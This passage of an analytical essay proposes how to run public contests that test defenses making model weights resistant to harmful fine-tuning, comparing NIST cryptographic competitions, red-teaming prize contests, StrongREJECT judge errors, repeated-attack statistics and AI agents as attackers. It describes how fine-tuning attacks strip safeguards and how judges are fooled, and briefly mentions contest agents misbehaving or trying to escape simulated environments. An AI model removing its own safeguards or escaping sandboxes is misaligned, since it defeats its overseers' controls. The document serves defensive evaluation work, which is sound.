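An organizer could measure how hard the attackers are trying by placing a few defenses that it already knows how to break among the real submissions, without telling the attackers which they are. If the attackers break nine out of ten of these, a real submission's survival is useful evidence that it resists tampering, but it is very little evidence if they break only two. The Ramanujan Machine (2026) ran a mathematics challenge with a similar mixture. The organizers knew proofs for some of the formulas and kept them encrypted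 for a while, and the other formulas had no known proof.

The known weaknesses would have to resemble the unknown ones, which is hard to arrange. Breaking a defense with a standard attack would show only that someone had run that attack.

### Papers, prizes and paid failure

NIST pays no prize money in its cryptographic competitions. People who break a candidate get a publication and a reputation, which for a young cryptographer can be worth more than a prize. They can also publish partial progress, such as an attack on a weakened version of a cipher or one slightly faster than the previous best. This gives them a reason to keep working on a design they have no prospect of breaking outright.

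AI contests mostly pay cash. OpenAI offered ten prizes of $50,000. The people who attacked defenses by hand for Nasr and colleagues competed for a first prize of $8,000 and six smaller prizes. In a contest that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, five people tied for the most successful attacks, with 924 each, and each won between about $3,700 and $9,300 in total. These sums are good rewards for a hobby, but probably not enough to persuade a specialist to give up several months.

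Cash attracts people whom an academic competition would miss. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. But the company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models, because setting up an attack on an AI agent takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot. The community still has about 15,000 members, though Fredrikson thinks it would be shrinking if the company had not worked to keep them interested. Attacking weights takes a different and probably rarer skill, so an organizer can expect at most hundreds of serious entrants, and perhaps only dozens.

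Prize rules also determine what attackers look for. Nasr and colleagues paid an extra $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each task, and other contestants could take the money by finding a shorter one, which is a good way to get short prompts. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) examines contests that publish each improvement immediately and let anyone build on it. If the whole prize goes to the final leader, someone can win all of it by copying the best entry and improving it by a hundredth of a point. A contest that pays for the cheapest attack on each defense would encourage this kind of copying. Paying for the first confirmed break would avoid the problem, because a copy would arrive too late to win.

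Neither arrangement rewards failed attacks, although a contest of this kind needs them almost as much as successful ones. If a defense survives, the public wants to know who tried to break it, what they tried and how much computing they used. Someone who spends a month failing to break a defense gets no paper or prize, so they have little reason to document the work. The organizer could pay a fixed fee for a properly documented attempt, whatever the result, and a larger amount for a break. It would have to check that the attempts were serious, perhaps by requiring each attack to succeed on the undefended control model first.

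Gray Swan's latest contest, which opened in October 2026, offers $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Developers have good reasons to pay for attacks on their own kind of product, but a company that submits a defense to a contest should not also set its attackers' rewards.

### Who attacks the submission nobody has heard of?

Attackers in NIST's process choose their own targets, and they prefer famous ones. Breaking a design by a well-known team makes a better paper than breaking one that nobody expected to win. An obscure submission may therefore survive a round because nobody looked at it closely.

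Some submissions would go unattacked even if attackers had no preferences. If a contest has 40 submissions and 30 attacking teams, and each team picks three submissions at random, the chance that no team picks a given submission is (1 − 3/40)³⁰, or about 10%, so around four of the 40 would go unattacked. If teams preferred some submissions to others, the number would be higher.

Amazon ensured that every defense was tested by having every attacking team face every defending team. That worked with five teams on each side and short conversations, but fine-tuning attacks on 40 defenses would cost too much for most teams. A cheaper rule is to assign each defense to at least two or three attacking teams and let the teams choose any further targets.

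The organizer could also run each attack that succeeds on one submission against all the others. CAISI found that attacks on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the reverse. If the same is true of attacks on weights, an attack on a famous defense would often break several obscure ones with little extra work. But the CAISI result concerns hidden instructions, and defenses against fine-tuning differ in how they change the weights, so the organizer would have to test whether attacks transfer in the same way.

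An organizer could also steer attackers by raising the reward on submissions that have had few attacks. In Vulcora's *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, a Swedish security firm similarly offered a reward that doubled every day up to a deadline. But an attacker who already has a break may wait for the reward to rise, betting that nobody else will find it in the meantime.

### Letting designers attack one another

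Designers of defenses against fine-tuning are among the few people who know how to attack such defenses. They have the software and the computing power, and they gain if a rival drops out. Cryptographers who submit designs to NIST routinely analyze other teams' designs. Excluding designers from attacking would waste much of the available talent.

If a team finds an attack that breaks both a rival's defense and its own, it has a reason not to report it, because both submissions would then fail. If the team keeps quiet, the organizer never learns that much of the field shares a weakness. This is quite likely to happen, because most of the defenses that Zloczower and colleagues classified use the same basic strategy.

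Amazon avoided the conflict by splitting the teams into attackers and defenders and ranking each side separately. It also shuffled the teams' identities before every tournament, so no team knew which opponent it was facing. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a contest between AI systems with 22 attackers and 21 defenders, in which teams could enter both sides. The organizers excluded matches between a team's own attacker and defender, which left 441 pairings. This prevents a team from losing to itself on purpose, but two friendly teams could still go easy on each other.

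For a contest on tamper-resistant weights, it seems best to let designers attack other teams' defenses, but to remove most of their incentive to hide attacks that also break their own. The organizer would run every reported attack on every submission, including the attacker's own. A team whose attack broke its own defense could keep the prize for the attack even though its defense was eliminated. Teams that cared more about winning than about the money might still withhold attacks, so independent attackers would have to remain the main source of evidence.

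### Unequal computing power

Cryptanalysts often work with pen, paper and an ordinary computer, but a fine-tuning attack needs expensive processors, and a thorough search for a good attack needs many runs. The hypothetical claim described earlier allowed attackers 2,000 hours of processor time. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, using the full budget once costs $6,000, and using it for each of 20 submissions costs $120,000. A doctoral student could not afford that, though a large AI company easily could.

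This favors defenses that are expensive to attack. A submission built on a large model may survive because only three teams could afford to run it, while a better defense on a small model is attacked by 50. Jane Street's large models had 671 billion parameters each, about a hundred times as many as the practice model, which may be one reason so few people solved them. The simplest remedy is for all submissions to use the same few small base models.

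Hacking contests have a similar problem. In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* (2026), the security firm OtterSec complains that AI has made them "pay-to-win", because a new model may solve in one attempt a puzzle that took months to design. The firm has put up $100,000 for contests that find a better format.

The Anti-BAD Challenge's *Competition Rules* let teams use any amount of computing while developing their methods, but required each method to finish the final test within 24 hours on a single processor of a specified type. This limit reduces inequality between teams only in the final test. In a contest on weights, a rich team could try thousands of attacks in private and submit the one that worked, which would then fit easily within the limit. The private search should count, since a real attacker would have to pay for it, but the organizer can't see it.

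Grants are a better remedy because they help poorer teams without requiring organizers to police richer ones. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a contest to train the best small language model, for which the cloud company Runpod provided $1 million in computing. More than 1,000 people took part over eight weeks, and OpenAI thought the grant did much to make the contest accessible.

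An organizer with less money would have to choose whom to support, and could do so through an open qualifying round. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a public exercise, run with NIST and open to any adult living in the United States, that enrolled 457 people. The organizers of a later exercise picked their attackers from the 30 highest scorers. A contest on weights could use the small or deliberately weakened versions of the defenses for its qualifying round, then give computing grants to the people who did well.

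Even with generous grants, contestants would be weaker than some real attackers. When OpenAI asked the evaluation organization METR to review its fine-tuning tests of gpt-oss, it set a limit on the attacker's resources. METR (2025) notes that the review therefore did not cover cases such as a biology start-up doing major retraining and then publishing its own weights. A contest would need a similar limit, and its results would apply only to attackers within that limit.

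### How outsiders can check the organizer

Several of these arrangements require the organizer to keep a secret, such as which submissions are deliberately weak, which questions will be on the final exam, or which harmless subject the defenses will have to suppress. Attackers and designers would have to trust the organizer not to change the secret after seeing the results. A cryptographic commitment removes most of the need for that trust.

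It relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and in practice nobody can find two files that give the same one or work backwards from the string to the file. Before the contest, the organizer writes down the secret answer m, picks a long random number r, and publishes only

c = hash(r, m).

Afterwards the organizer reveals r and m. Anyone can put them through the same function and check that the result is c. If the organizer had changed the answer in the meantime, the result would not match c.

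The random number prevents guessing. If the secret were only the name of one of seven models, anyone could hash all seven names and see which one matched. A 256-bit random number has far too many possible values to try.

Vulcora's contest involved seven openly published models. Entrants had to recover the exact sentence that triggered a backdoor in one of them. Vulcora published a commitment to the answer before the launch and promised to reveal the answer when the contest ended. According to *Witness it*, a page that accompanies the contest, the commitment also covered checksums of all seven model files, so the company could not quietly replace a model. Vulcora revealed the answer for one of the seven models in advance so entrants could practice the check.

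For fine-tuning defenses, the random seeds for the organizer's own training runs may be the most useful thing to commit to. An organizer that favors one defense could retrain it ten times and report the three best results. If the organizer commits to three seeds in advance, anyone with the training code can later confirm that it used them.

A commitment proves that the organizer has not changed the answer, but not that the exam was fair or that the organizer did not give the answer to a friend. An organizer could publish commitments to several different answers and later open only the one that suited it, so the rules should require it to open every commitment it makes.

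### AI agents as attackers

AI agents could soon do much of the attacking, and perhaps already can, but in early 2025 they were not very good at it. AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark published that year, tested whether an agent could break defenses for image classifiers without human help, given the defenses' code. The agent that the benchmark's designers built broke 75% of the defenses that people had written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research projects. Research code is messy, and much of the work was getting it to run properly.

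By the summer of 2026, agents were finding attacks that experts had missed. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary of CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks drawn mainly from four NIST competitions. Five leading models each tried to break the schemes. They broke 65% to 86% of those with a known practical attack. Where no practical attack was known, they broke 6 to 12 schemes at full strength and 24 to 61 weakened versions.

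The models also found a previously unknown attack on the cipher SpoC and an error in the published security proof of the encryption scheme KINDI. Both were unsuccessful candidates in NIST competitions, and human experts had presumably moved on to the designs still in the running. Agents don't depend on the incentive of a famous target, so they may be the best way to get obscure submissions tested.

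Neither benchmark includes a fine-tuning defense, so it is uncertain how well agents would do against one. There is reason to expect them to do well, because much of the work is running an attack, checking the score, changing the settings and trying again, and a program can compute most of the scores. Agents have also kept improving since the summer. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network that the UK AI Security Institute had built to test hacking skills.

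If agents can carry out the attacks, the organizer can ensure that every submission is tested by having the same agents make the same number of attempts on each defense before human attackers start. This would replace a fixed list of attacks with a standard attacker that reads the paper, studies the code and adapts. It would also produce a complete record of failed attacks, which human attackers rarely provide.

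Routine attempts may cost little more than the fine-tuning itself, but difficult ones can be expensive. The attack that Anthropic's Mythos Preview found on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, cost about $100,000, according to a reader's comment on Schneier's post. An organizer could not spend that much on each of 40 submissions and would probably have to save such expensive searches for the finalists.

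Many failed attempts by agents are also weaker evidence than they appear, because attempts by the same model are not independent. If they were, and each had a 2% chance of success, 100 attempts would succeed at least once 87% of the time, so 100 failures would be fairly reassuring. But if the model has never thought of a certain kind of attack, the hundredth attempt will miss it just as the first did. Using models from several developers would help, as would letting the human attackers concentrate on unusual ideas.

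AI agents that enter on behalf of contestants create more work for the organizer. Most entrants in OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest used them, and OpenAI received over 2,000 submissions, at times hundreds in a day. Many were small changes to the leading entry. When an entry that broke the rules got an unusually good score, other agents sometimes copied it and built on its invalid approach. OpenAI had to build its own agent to sort the submissions and pass suspicious ones to human reviewers. Organizers of a contest on tamper-resistant weights should expect a similarly large number of claimed breaks, many of them copies of the same mistake.

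Agents also need supervision, particularly when their job is to make a model more dangerous. Gray Swan requires a person to direct each agent in its contest and bars anyone who ignores an agent's misbehavior. It also watches for agents that try to escape the simulated environment. A contestant's agent could publish an attacked model by mistake, whereas an organizer that ran its own agents could keep the attacked models on its own machines.

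## Deciding whether a defense has been broken

The organizer has to rule on every claimed break, whether people or AI agents carry out the attacks. In cryptography, this is usually easy when the attack is practical. Someone who claims to have recovered a secret key can quickly prove it by decrypting a test message, and anyone can check a forged signature with the scheme's own verification program. But if a paper argues that a cipher can be broken in 2¹⁰⁰ operations, not the 2¹²⁸ its designers claimed, nobody can run the attack, so experts have to check the reasoning.

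An attack on a fine-tuning defense produces an altered model, and someone has to decide whether that model is harmful enough for the defense to count as broken. Software can score a multiple-choice exam, but a test of refusal may produce hundreds of free-text answers, so a second language model, called the judge, usually grades them and can make mistakes.

### How the StrongREJECT judge scores answers

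The harmfulness scores in TamperBench and *A Few Steps Further* come from a judge called StrongREJECT. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) designed it in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* because many researchers counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. One published jailbreak had a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4, but when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce it, the answers were mostly empty or incoherent.

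StrongREJECT gives each answer a score from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

The judge sets "refused" to 1 if the model declined to answer and to 0 otherwise. It also rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1. If the model didn't refuse, the score is the average of the two rescaled ratings, so an answer rated 4 for specific and 3 for convincing scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. The formula has no separate term for whether the answer is true, so a detailed and confident answer can score highly even if it is wrong.

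To test the judge, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers and took the median rating for each. The judge's score differed from the median by only 0.077 on average, but most of the answers were harmless and easy for the judge to score. On answers that people considered at least partly harmful, the average difference was 0.196, and a ruling on whether a defense has been broken is likely to depend on answers of this kind.

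*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two sets of answers. StrongREJECT came second on both, agreeing with people 89.5% of the time on one set and 93.0% on the other. High agreement can make a judge look better than it is when few attacks succeed. In the second set, people had labeled only 73 of 330 answers as successful attacks, so a judge that marked every attack as failed would have been right 78% of the time. One of the six judges was right 85.5% of the time on this set, but more than a third of the answers it marked as successful attacks were not.

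*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a much worse result for StrongREJECT. Of 6,642 answers that StrongREJECT had marked as harmful, human labelers judged only 1,437, or 22%, to be harmful. (The 22% follows from the paper's counts, but the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) The human standard was fairly lenient, since an answer could count as harmful even if its instructions would not have worked. Four other judges, tested on a balanced selection of the same answers, did little better than chance.

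These findings are compatible with Mu's. Mu used a mixture of successful and failed attacks, whereas *A Coin Flip for Safety* covers only answers that one judge had already counted as successful. Some came from an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts at each question. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers will flag about 100 in 10,000, so an attacker who keeps the highest-scoring answer may well keep one of those mistakes. Contestants will also try many attacks and submit the one with the best score, so an organizer should expect more judge errors among claimed breaks than among ordinary answers.

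Averaging over several hundred questions cancels some random errors, but it doesn't help if the judge is biased. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected result as

reported success rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from both. But its mistakes are of different kinds, so it reports success rates of 46% for one system and 60% for the other. If the threshold for a break were 50%, the organizer would rule that only one had failed.

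A fine-tuning defense could easily cause such a bias, because some defenses change how the model writes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that circuit breaking, which can make a model produce meaningless text when asked for something harmful, may make judges even less accurate. Using several judges does not reliably solve the problem, because on some kinds of request the judges in that study agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

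### Harmful, but still capable

A high harmfulness score is only half of a successful attack, because the altered model must also stay within the capability bound. In the notation used earlier, an attack a on the published weights θ is a break if it stays within the budget and satisfies both

H(a(θ)) > τ and G(θ) − G(a(θ)) ≤ δ.

TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, limited an attacked model's capability loss to 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning exam with ten options per question. The model Qwen3-8B originally scored 59%, so an attacked version had to score at least 53%.

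When Hossain and colleagues loosened the bound to 20%, the attacks reached higher harmfulness scores, especially on two of the smaller Qwen3 models. When they removed it, the search for the highest harmfulness score sometimes selected badly damaged models. One attack on Qwen3-8B cut its exam score from 59% to 18%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Such models still scored as harmful on StrongREJECT, although they may have been too damaged to give an attacker practical help. A separate bound is needed largely because StrongREJECT measures usefulness imperfectly.

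Attacks on a model's inputs can also make the model less capable. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks and found that those best at overcoming refusals tended to worsen models' performance, even on ordinary exam questions.

No value for the bound is obviously correct, and the choice can decide a ruling. *A Few Steps Further* includes a defense called CTRAP, which is meant to make a model lose its general ability if someone fine-tunes it for harm. In one attack on a Zephyr model with this defense, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while general ability fell from 57.4% to 50.1%, a relative loss of about 13%. The attack would count as a break under a 20% bound but not under a 10% one. (The study measured ability with different exams from TamperBench's.) An organizer who chose the bound after seeing this result could be accused of choosing the winner, so the bound needs to be in the published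 rules.

One objection to any such bound is that real attackers may not need the model to keep its general ability. Someone who wants help with a dangerous biology project may not care that the model has forgotten history. Hossain and colleagues accept this possibility but defend the bound as a practical way to avoid being misled by the harmfulness score. It seems sensible to also test abilities related to the harm, such as ordinary biology for a defense against biological misuse, and to publish attacks that exceed the bound without counting them as breaks.

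The exam also has to be long enough to detect the permitted loss. For a model that starts at 45%, a 10% relative loss is only 4.5 points. About 2,500 questions would be adequate, with a standard error of roughly one point, but a few hundred would leave many cases in doubt. The marking has to distinguish wrong answers from badly formatted ones. The TAR model in TamperBench failed to give a letter in 22% of its answers, and the software marked these wrong. When a language model marked the full answers instead, the score rose from 18% to 24%. If an attack disrupted only the answer format, the same software could report a large loss of ability, and the defense could be wrongly judged to have held.

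### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Fine-tuning involves chance, and Qi and colleagues defeated two defenses partly by repeating attacks that had failed before. Suppose that one run of an attack succeeds with probability p and that the runs are independent. The probability that at least one of n runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.2, this gives 20% for one run, about 67% for five and 89% for ten.

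An average over the runs hides this, just as the average over 28 attacks on TAR hid the two that succeeded. When an attacker can easily make many attempts, the organizer should judge the defense by its worst run. The attacker can also stop partway through a run. In one attack in *A Few Steps Further*, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, so testing only the final model would have missed the peak.

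The number of attempts matters less when each one takes a lot of processor time. The hypothetical claim described earlier allowed 2,000 hours across all attempts. Within that limit, an attack that takes 200 hours can be run ten times, but one that takes 1,000 hours can be run only twice. With p = 0.2, the chance that at least one of those two runs succeeds is 36%.

Many teams attacking the same defense can together use far more than the budget, so eventually one may get lucky. The organizer can allow for this by repeating the attack to estimate p, the probability that a run succeeds. An attacker needs 1/p runs on average to succeed once. If each run takes 200 hours, an attack with p = 0.2 takes an average of 1,000 hours per success, well within the budget, but one with p = 0.02 takes 10,000. In both cases, the claim that no model produced within the budget will pass the exam is literally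 false, because a single successful run takes only 200 hours. An organizer who prefers to judge attacks by their average hours per success would have to say so in the rules.

Results based on different numbers of attempts aren't comparable either. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak and 31% for an older one, but the new method had 392 attempts at each question and the old one had only one. Even an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. A contest should fix how many answers the model gives to each question, separately from how many times an attacker may fine-tune it.

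Judge errors accumulate across attacks. If each failed attack has a 1% chance of passing the test by mistake, 100 failed attacks have a 63% chance of producing at least one false break. The organizer should therefore test the winning model again on new questions before announcing a result.

### Checks before a ruling

At least six safeguards seem worth having:

| Safeguard | What it prevents | How its absence shows |
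|---|---|---|
| Hidden test questions | Attackers training a model on the exam itself | The score drops sharply on new questions of equal difficulty |
| A control model, attacked in the same way | Crediting or blaming the defense for an effect of the attack or the test | Nobody can tell whether the defense made any difference |
| Reruns by a second party | Accepting a coding error, an undeclared shortcut or a very lucky run | Other teams can't repeat the result |
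| Fixed software versions | Scores changing because a program has changed | The same saved answers get a different score later |
| People checking judged answers | Letting the judge's mistakes decide the result | Answers marked harmful turn out to be useless |
| An appeal by the submitter | Misreading the claim or miscounting the budget | The dispute continues after the ruling, with no agreed way to settle it |

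Hidden questions are useful only if they are about as hard as the public ones. The organizer can check this by giving both sets to the control model. If the control model scores 70% on each and an attacked model scores 68% on the public set but 30% on the hidden set, the attacker has probably trained it to answer the public questions without teaching it the wider subject. An attacker can do the same with refusals by training the model to comply with only the published requests.

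The control shows how an attack works on a model with no defense, but the organizer also needs to know how a safe model would score on the test. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a procedure that succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models provides no evidence about which kind it was used on. For defenses that remove knowledge, the organizer could therefore add a model that never learned the subject. If that model also passes the exam, the questions are flawed.

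The second party should rerun the attack from the published defended model instead of only testing the altered model the attacker submits. Otherwise, the attacker could have copied weights from the control or exceeded the budget without anyone noticing. One failed rerun is weak evidence that an attack doesn't work. If an attack works 20% of the time, the second party needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. That many runs take a lot of compute, so attackers should record their random seeds and software versions to help the second party closely repeat the successful run.

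The judge also needs a fixed version. Souly and colleagues warn that a judge hosted by another company may change without notice, and they offer a small version that researchers can download and keep. But the two versions of StrongREJECT give different scores. In TamperBench, the Qwen3-4B model's average score under malicious attacks was 0.76 with the hosted judge and 0.62 with the downloadable one. If the threshold for a break were 0.7, that average would count as a break only with the hosted judge.

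Human checks are affordable if people read only a sample of the answers. Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 on their 1,361 answers, or less than $2 per answer for five readers. At that price, checking 200 answers would cost under $400, though experts in biology or cybersecurity would charge far more. The readers shouldn't know which answers came from the defended model. They should also read some answers that the judge marked harmless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* checked only answers flagged as harmful, so it couldn't measure how much harm the judge missed. It did use the checks to correct its results, multiplying each attack's success rate by the share of flagged answers that people had confirmed. After this correction, the attack that had looked strongest in one comparison came last.

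An appeal should have a short deadline and limited grounds. The submitter could argue, for example, that the attack used a method the claim had excluded or that the scoring was wrong, but could not rewrite the claim. To make an appeal possible, the organizer would have to give the submitter the attack code, the records of each run and, where it is safe, the altered model. Competing teams should not decide the appeal. Attackers should probably also be able to appeal when the organizer rejects their attacks, since a mistaken rejection leaves the public relying on a defense that doesn't work.

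### Full breaks, partial breaks and faulty tests

A confirmed attack can show that a defense has no value, or only that it is weaker than its designers claimed. Suppose the designers claim resistance to 2,000 hours of processor time, and removing the same safeguard from the control model takes 20 hours. If an attack defeats the defended model in 25 hours, the defense has added almost nothing, and the organizer should record a full break. If the most efficient successful attack takes 600 hours, the claim is still false, but attackers need 30 times as much computation as they would without the defense. This is a partial break, similar to finding that a cipher belongs in a lower strength category than its designers chose.

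For either kind of break, the record should state the confirmed attack with the smallest budget, how often it succeeded, the harmfulness and general ability of the attacked model, and the same figures for the control. For a partial break, it should also list the largest standard budget at which nobody has yet defeated the defense. The record should identify the base models on which the attack worked, because a defense may fail on only one of its three. Failure on one would still refute a claim that covered all three. If a second party can't reproduce an attack, the organizer should list it as unconfirmed and not count it for or against the defense.

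Finding a flaw in the evaluation is different from breaking a defense, because the flaw is in the test and may affect every submission. For example, Qi and colleagues found that changing the question format raised the first TAR model's exam score without any fine-tuning.

The organizer should record a flaw in the test under the test's name, describe it publicly, correct it and rescore every affected submission, whether the flaw helped or hurt the defense. An exam produces false breaks if anyone can pass it by choosing the longest answer, and it misses real breaks if it rejects correct answers in an unexpected format. If a defense fails the corrected test, the organizer can record a break, with the new score as evidence.

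## Rounds, repairs and eliminations

After confirming a break, an organizer has to decide whether to eliminate the defense or let its designers repair it and continue. It also has to decide how long the unbroken defenses should stay under attack before anyone relies on them. NIST has faced both decisions in four large selection processes, and several of its candidates failed only after years of public analysis.

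### How NIST narrows the field

The number of candidates fell as follows:

| Process | Accepted | After round one | After round two | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES, a cipher | 15 (1998) | 5 (1999) | – | 1 winner (2000) |
| SHA-3, a hash function | 51 (2008) | 14 (2009) | 5 (2010) | 1 winner (2012) |
| Post-quantum algorithms | 69 (2017) | 26 (2019) | 15 (2020) | 4 selections (2022), 1 more (2025) |
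| Additional signatures | 40 (2023) | 14 (2024) | 9 (2026) | Still running |

The AES and SHA-3 competitions each had a single winner, but NIST wanted several post-quantum algorithms. In July 2022 it selected four and advanced four others to a fourth round. It selected HQC from that round in March 2025. The rounds have tended to get longer as the field has shrunk. The first post-quantum round took about a year, and the fourth took more than two and a half years. In the search for additional signatures, the second round took 18 months, and NIST expects the third to take about two years, according to its *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026).

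NIST divided the 15 candidates in the third post-quantum round into seven finalists and eight alternates. Alagic and colleagues explain that the finalists suited most uses and were likely to be ready for a standard soon after the round. NIST kept some alternates that performed poorly because it had high confidence in their security, others that performed acceptably but needed more analysis, and a few because they differed from the finalists or had room to improve. Two of the five algorithms NIST selected, HQC and one of the four chosen in 2022, started the round as alternates.

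Between rounds, designers may submit tweaks, which are minor changes to a design or its code. NIST encouraged some of these, for example to protect against attacks on many users at once. Alagic and colleagues report that in the fourth round, most tweaks corrected small problems or clarified the specification, and that NIST did not permit major redesigns. A tweaked package had to meet the same requirements as the original, and NIST posted it for public review.

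Teams with similar designs could also merge. Bernstein's *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023) counts four mergers among the 26 candidates in the second round. One merger, Round5, combined a submission called Round2 with parts of HILA5, which analysts had already broken, but left out the parts that had made the attack possible.

According to NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures*, anyone can file an official comment on a candidate, and NIST posts all relevant comments in full. In its third-round status report, NIST gives reasons for rejecting candidates as well as for selecting them, but it explained less in 2019. Bernstein complains that in the first-round report, NIST listed attractive features of the 26 successful candidates but not how much weight each carried. In a talk, NIST named the submissions it considered broken and a few that were too inefficient, but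 left 17 rejections unexplained. An AI competition should give a reason for every rejection, partly because the next group of designers could learn from it.

### Rainbow and SIKE

Rainbow was one of three signature schemes among the 2020 finalists. In 2022, Ward Beullens published an attack that recovered the secret key of its smallest version in 53 hours on average, using an ordinary laptop. That version appears to have had the same parameters since the original submission in 2017, so it had been open to public attack for more than four years. NIST dropped Rainbow that July. Rainbow extended an older, simpler scheme called UOV. A team that includes Beullens and two of Rainbow's original designers later submitted UOV itself, which is now a third-round candidate in NIST's search for additional signature schemes.

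SIKE, a method for establishing shared keys, lasted slightly longer. NIST advanced it to the fourth round in July 2022, and a few weeks later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke its smallest version in about ten minutes on a single processor core. Another pair of researchers had independently found a fast attack. A later improvement broke a larger version in 11 seconds. During the first round, analysts had discussed reasons to think SIKE was harder to attack than its designers claimed. The designers accepted that SIKE was insecure and advised people to stop using it.

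### HAWK

HAWK is a fast signature scheme with small signatures. Its security depends on how hard it is to find the rotation that turns one lattice into another. In 2024, researchers found a symmetry, a way of mapping the lattice onto itself, that undermined one of HAWK's original assumptions. The designers amended the assumption to allow for that symmetry and stayed in the competition. Ludo Pulles, one of the designers, and van Gent then showed that an attacker who knew a certain kind of symmetry could halve the number of bits of security, but nobody knew how to find one (van Gent and Pulles, 2025).

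NIST advanced HAWK to the third round on May 14, 2026, citing its strong performance and an implementation that needs only integer arithmetic (quoted in Saarinen, 2026, *On AI & Cryptanalysis*). NIST also encouraged further analysis of the assumptions behind HAWK's security.

In June, Anthropic privately told HAWK's designers that it had used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack on the scheme. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The supervising researcher was not an expert in lattice cryptography and mostly advised on how to organize the work. One AI agent dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible before a second found a way to make it work. The agents had, in effect, found the kind of symmetry van Gent and Pulles had warned about. According to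 Universiteit Leiden (2026), van Gent now thinks that only one modest step had been missing.

The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic published the attack on July 28 and that the designers withdrew HAWK the next day, after confirming it. In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis (2026) estimate that the attack reduces the number of operations needed to recover a key from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ for HAWK-512, and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for the larger HAWK-1024. They also recovered a key for a much smaller version, HAWK-256, in a few hours on one server.

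The attack on HAWK-512 is still far from practical, since a computer performing a billion billion operations per second would need about ten million years to complete it. But NIST requires every candidate to be at least as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key, which it estimates would take 2¹⁴³ operations. The attack moved HAWK-512 from slightly above that minimum to far below it. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but remove many of the advantages that made HAWK attractive. Léo Ducas, another of the designers, told Universiteit Leiden that HAWK was less secure than hoped but not completely broken.

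Another attack on HAWK, posted on June 25, did not work as hoped. Its authors conjectured that it would be fast even against large keys, but said they had not tested their mathematical assumptions and did not claim to have broken HAWK. Saarinen spent about two days implementing much of the attack with the help of AI models. When he doubled the size of a toy version, a quantity closely tied to the running time grew about 360-fold, much more than predicted. He traced the problem to one faulty assumption and published his analysis ten days after the original paper. One author later acknowledged the error.

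### Did the process work?

NIST standardized none of these three schemes, so it is reasonable to say the process worked. Anthropic takes this view of HAWK, since public review is meant to find weaknesses before anyone depends on a design. NIST also took about two years to standardize the first three post-quantum algorithms after selecting them. Even if it had selected SIKE in July 2022, the attack would have appeared long before the standard did.

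The algorithms that NIST did standardize have held up so far, but at the end of November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the 2024 standards. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reports that an independent group of 21 cryptographers found no practical threat. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not be nearly enough to break the smallest versions. But Anthropic is now less confident that this type of lattice will remain secure in the long term, and the cryptographers expect others to improve the attack.

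Surviving several rounds may be weaker evidence of security than it seems. By June 2022, SIKE had survived more than four years of public analysis in a competition that attracted many of the world's cryptography experts, but by August it had been broken. NIST never standardized SIKE, but that was partly a matter of timing, and an attack found five years later might have come too late to prevent standardization.

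Bernstein tried to measure how reliable survival is. He took the 69 submissions from 2017 in their original form and counted one as broken if, by November 2023, its smallest version was publicly known to be easier to break than AES with a 128-bit key. His results were:

| Submissions | Number | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the first round | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
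| Unbroken, and NIST advanced them | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Unbroken, and NIST rejected them | 20 | 2 | 10% |

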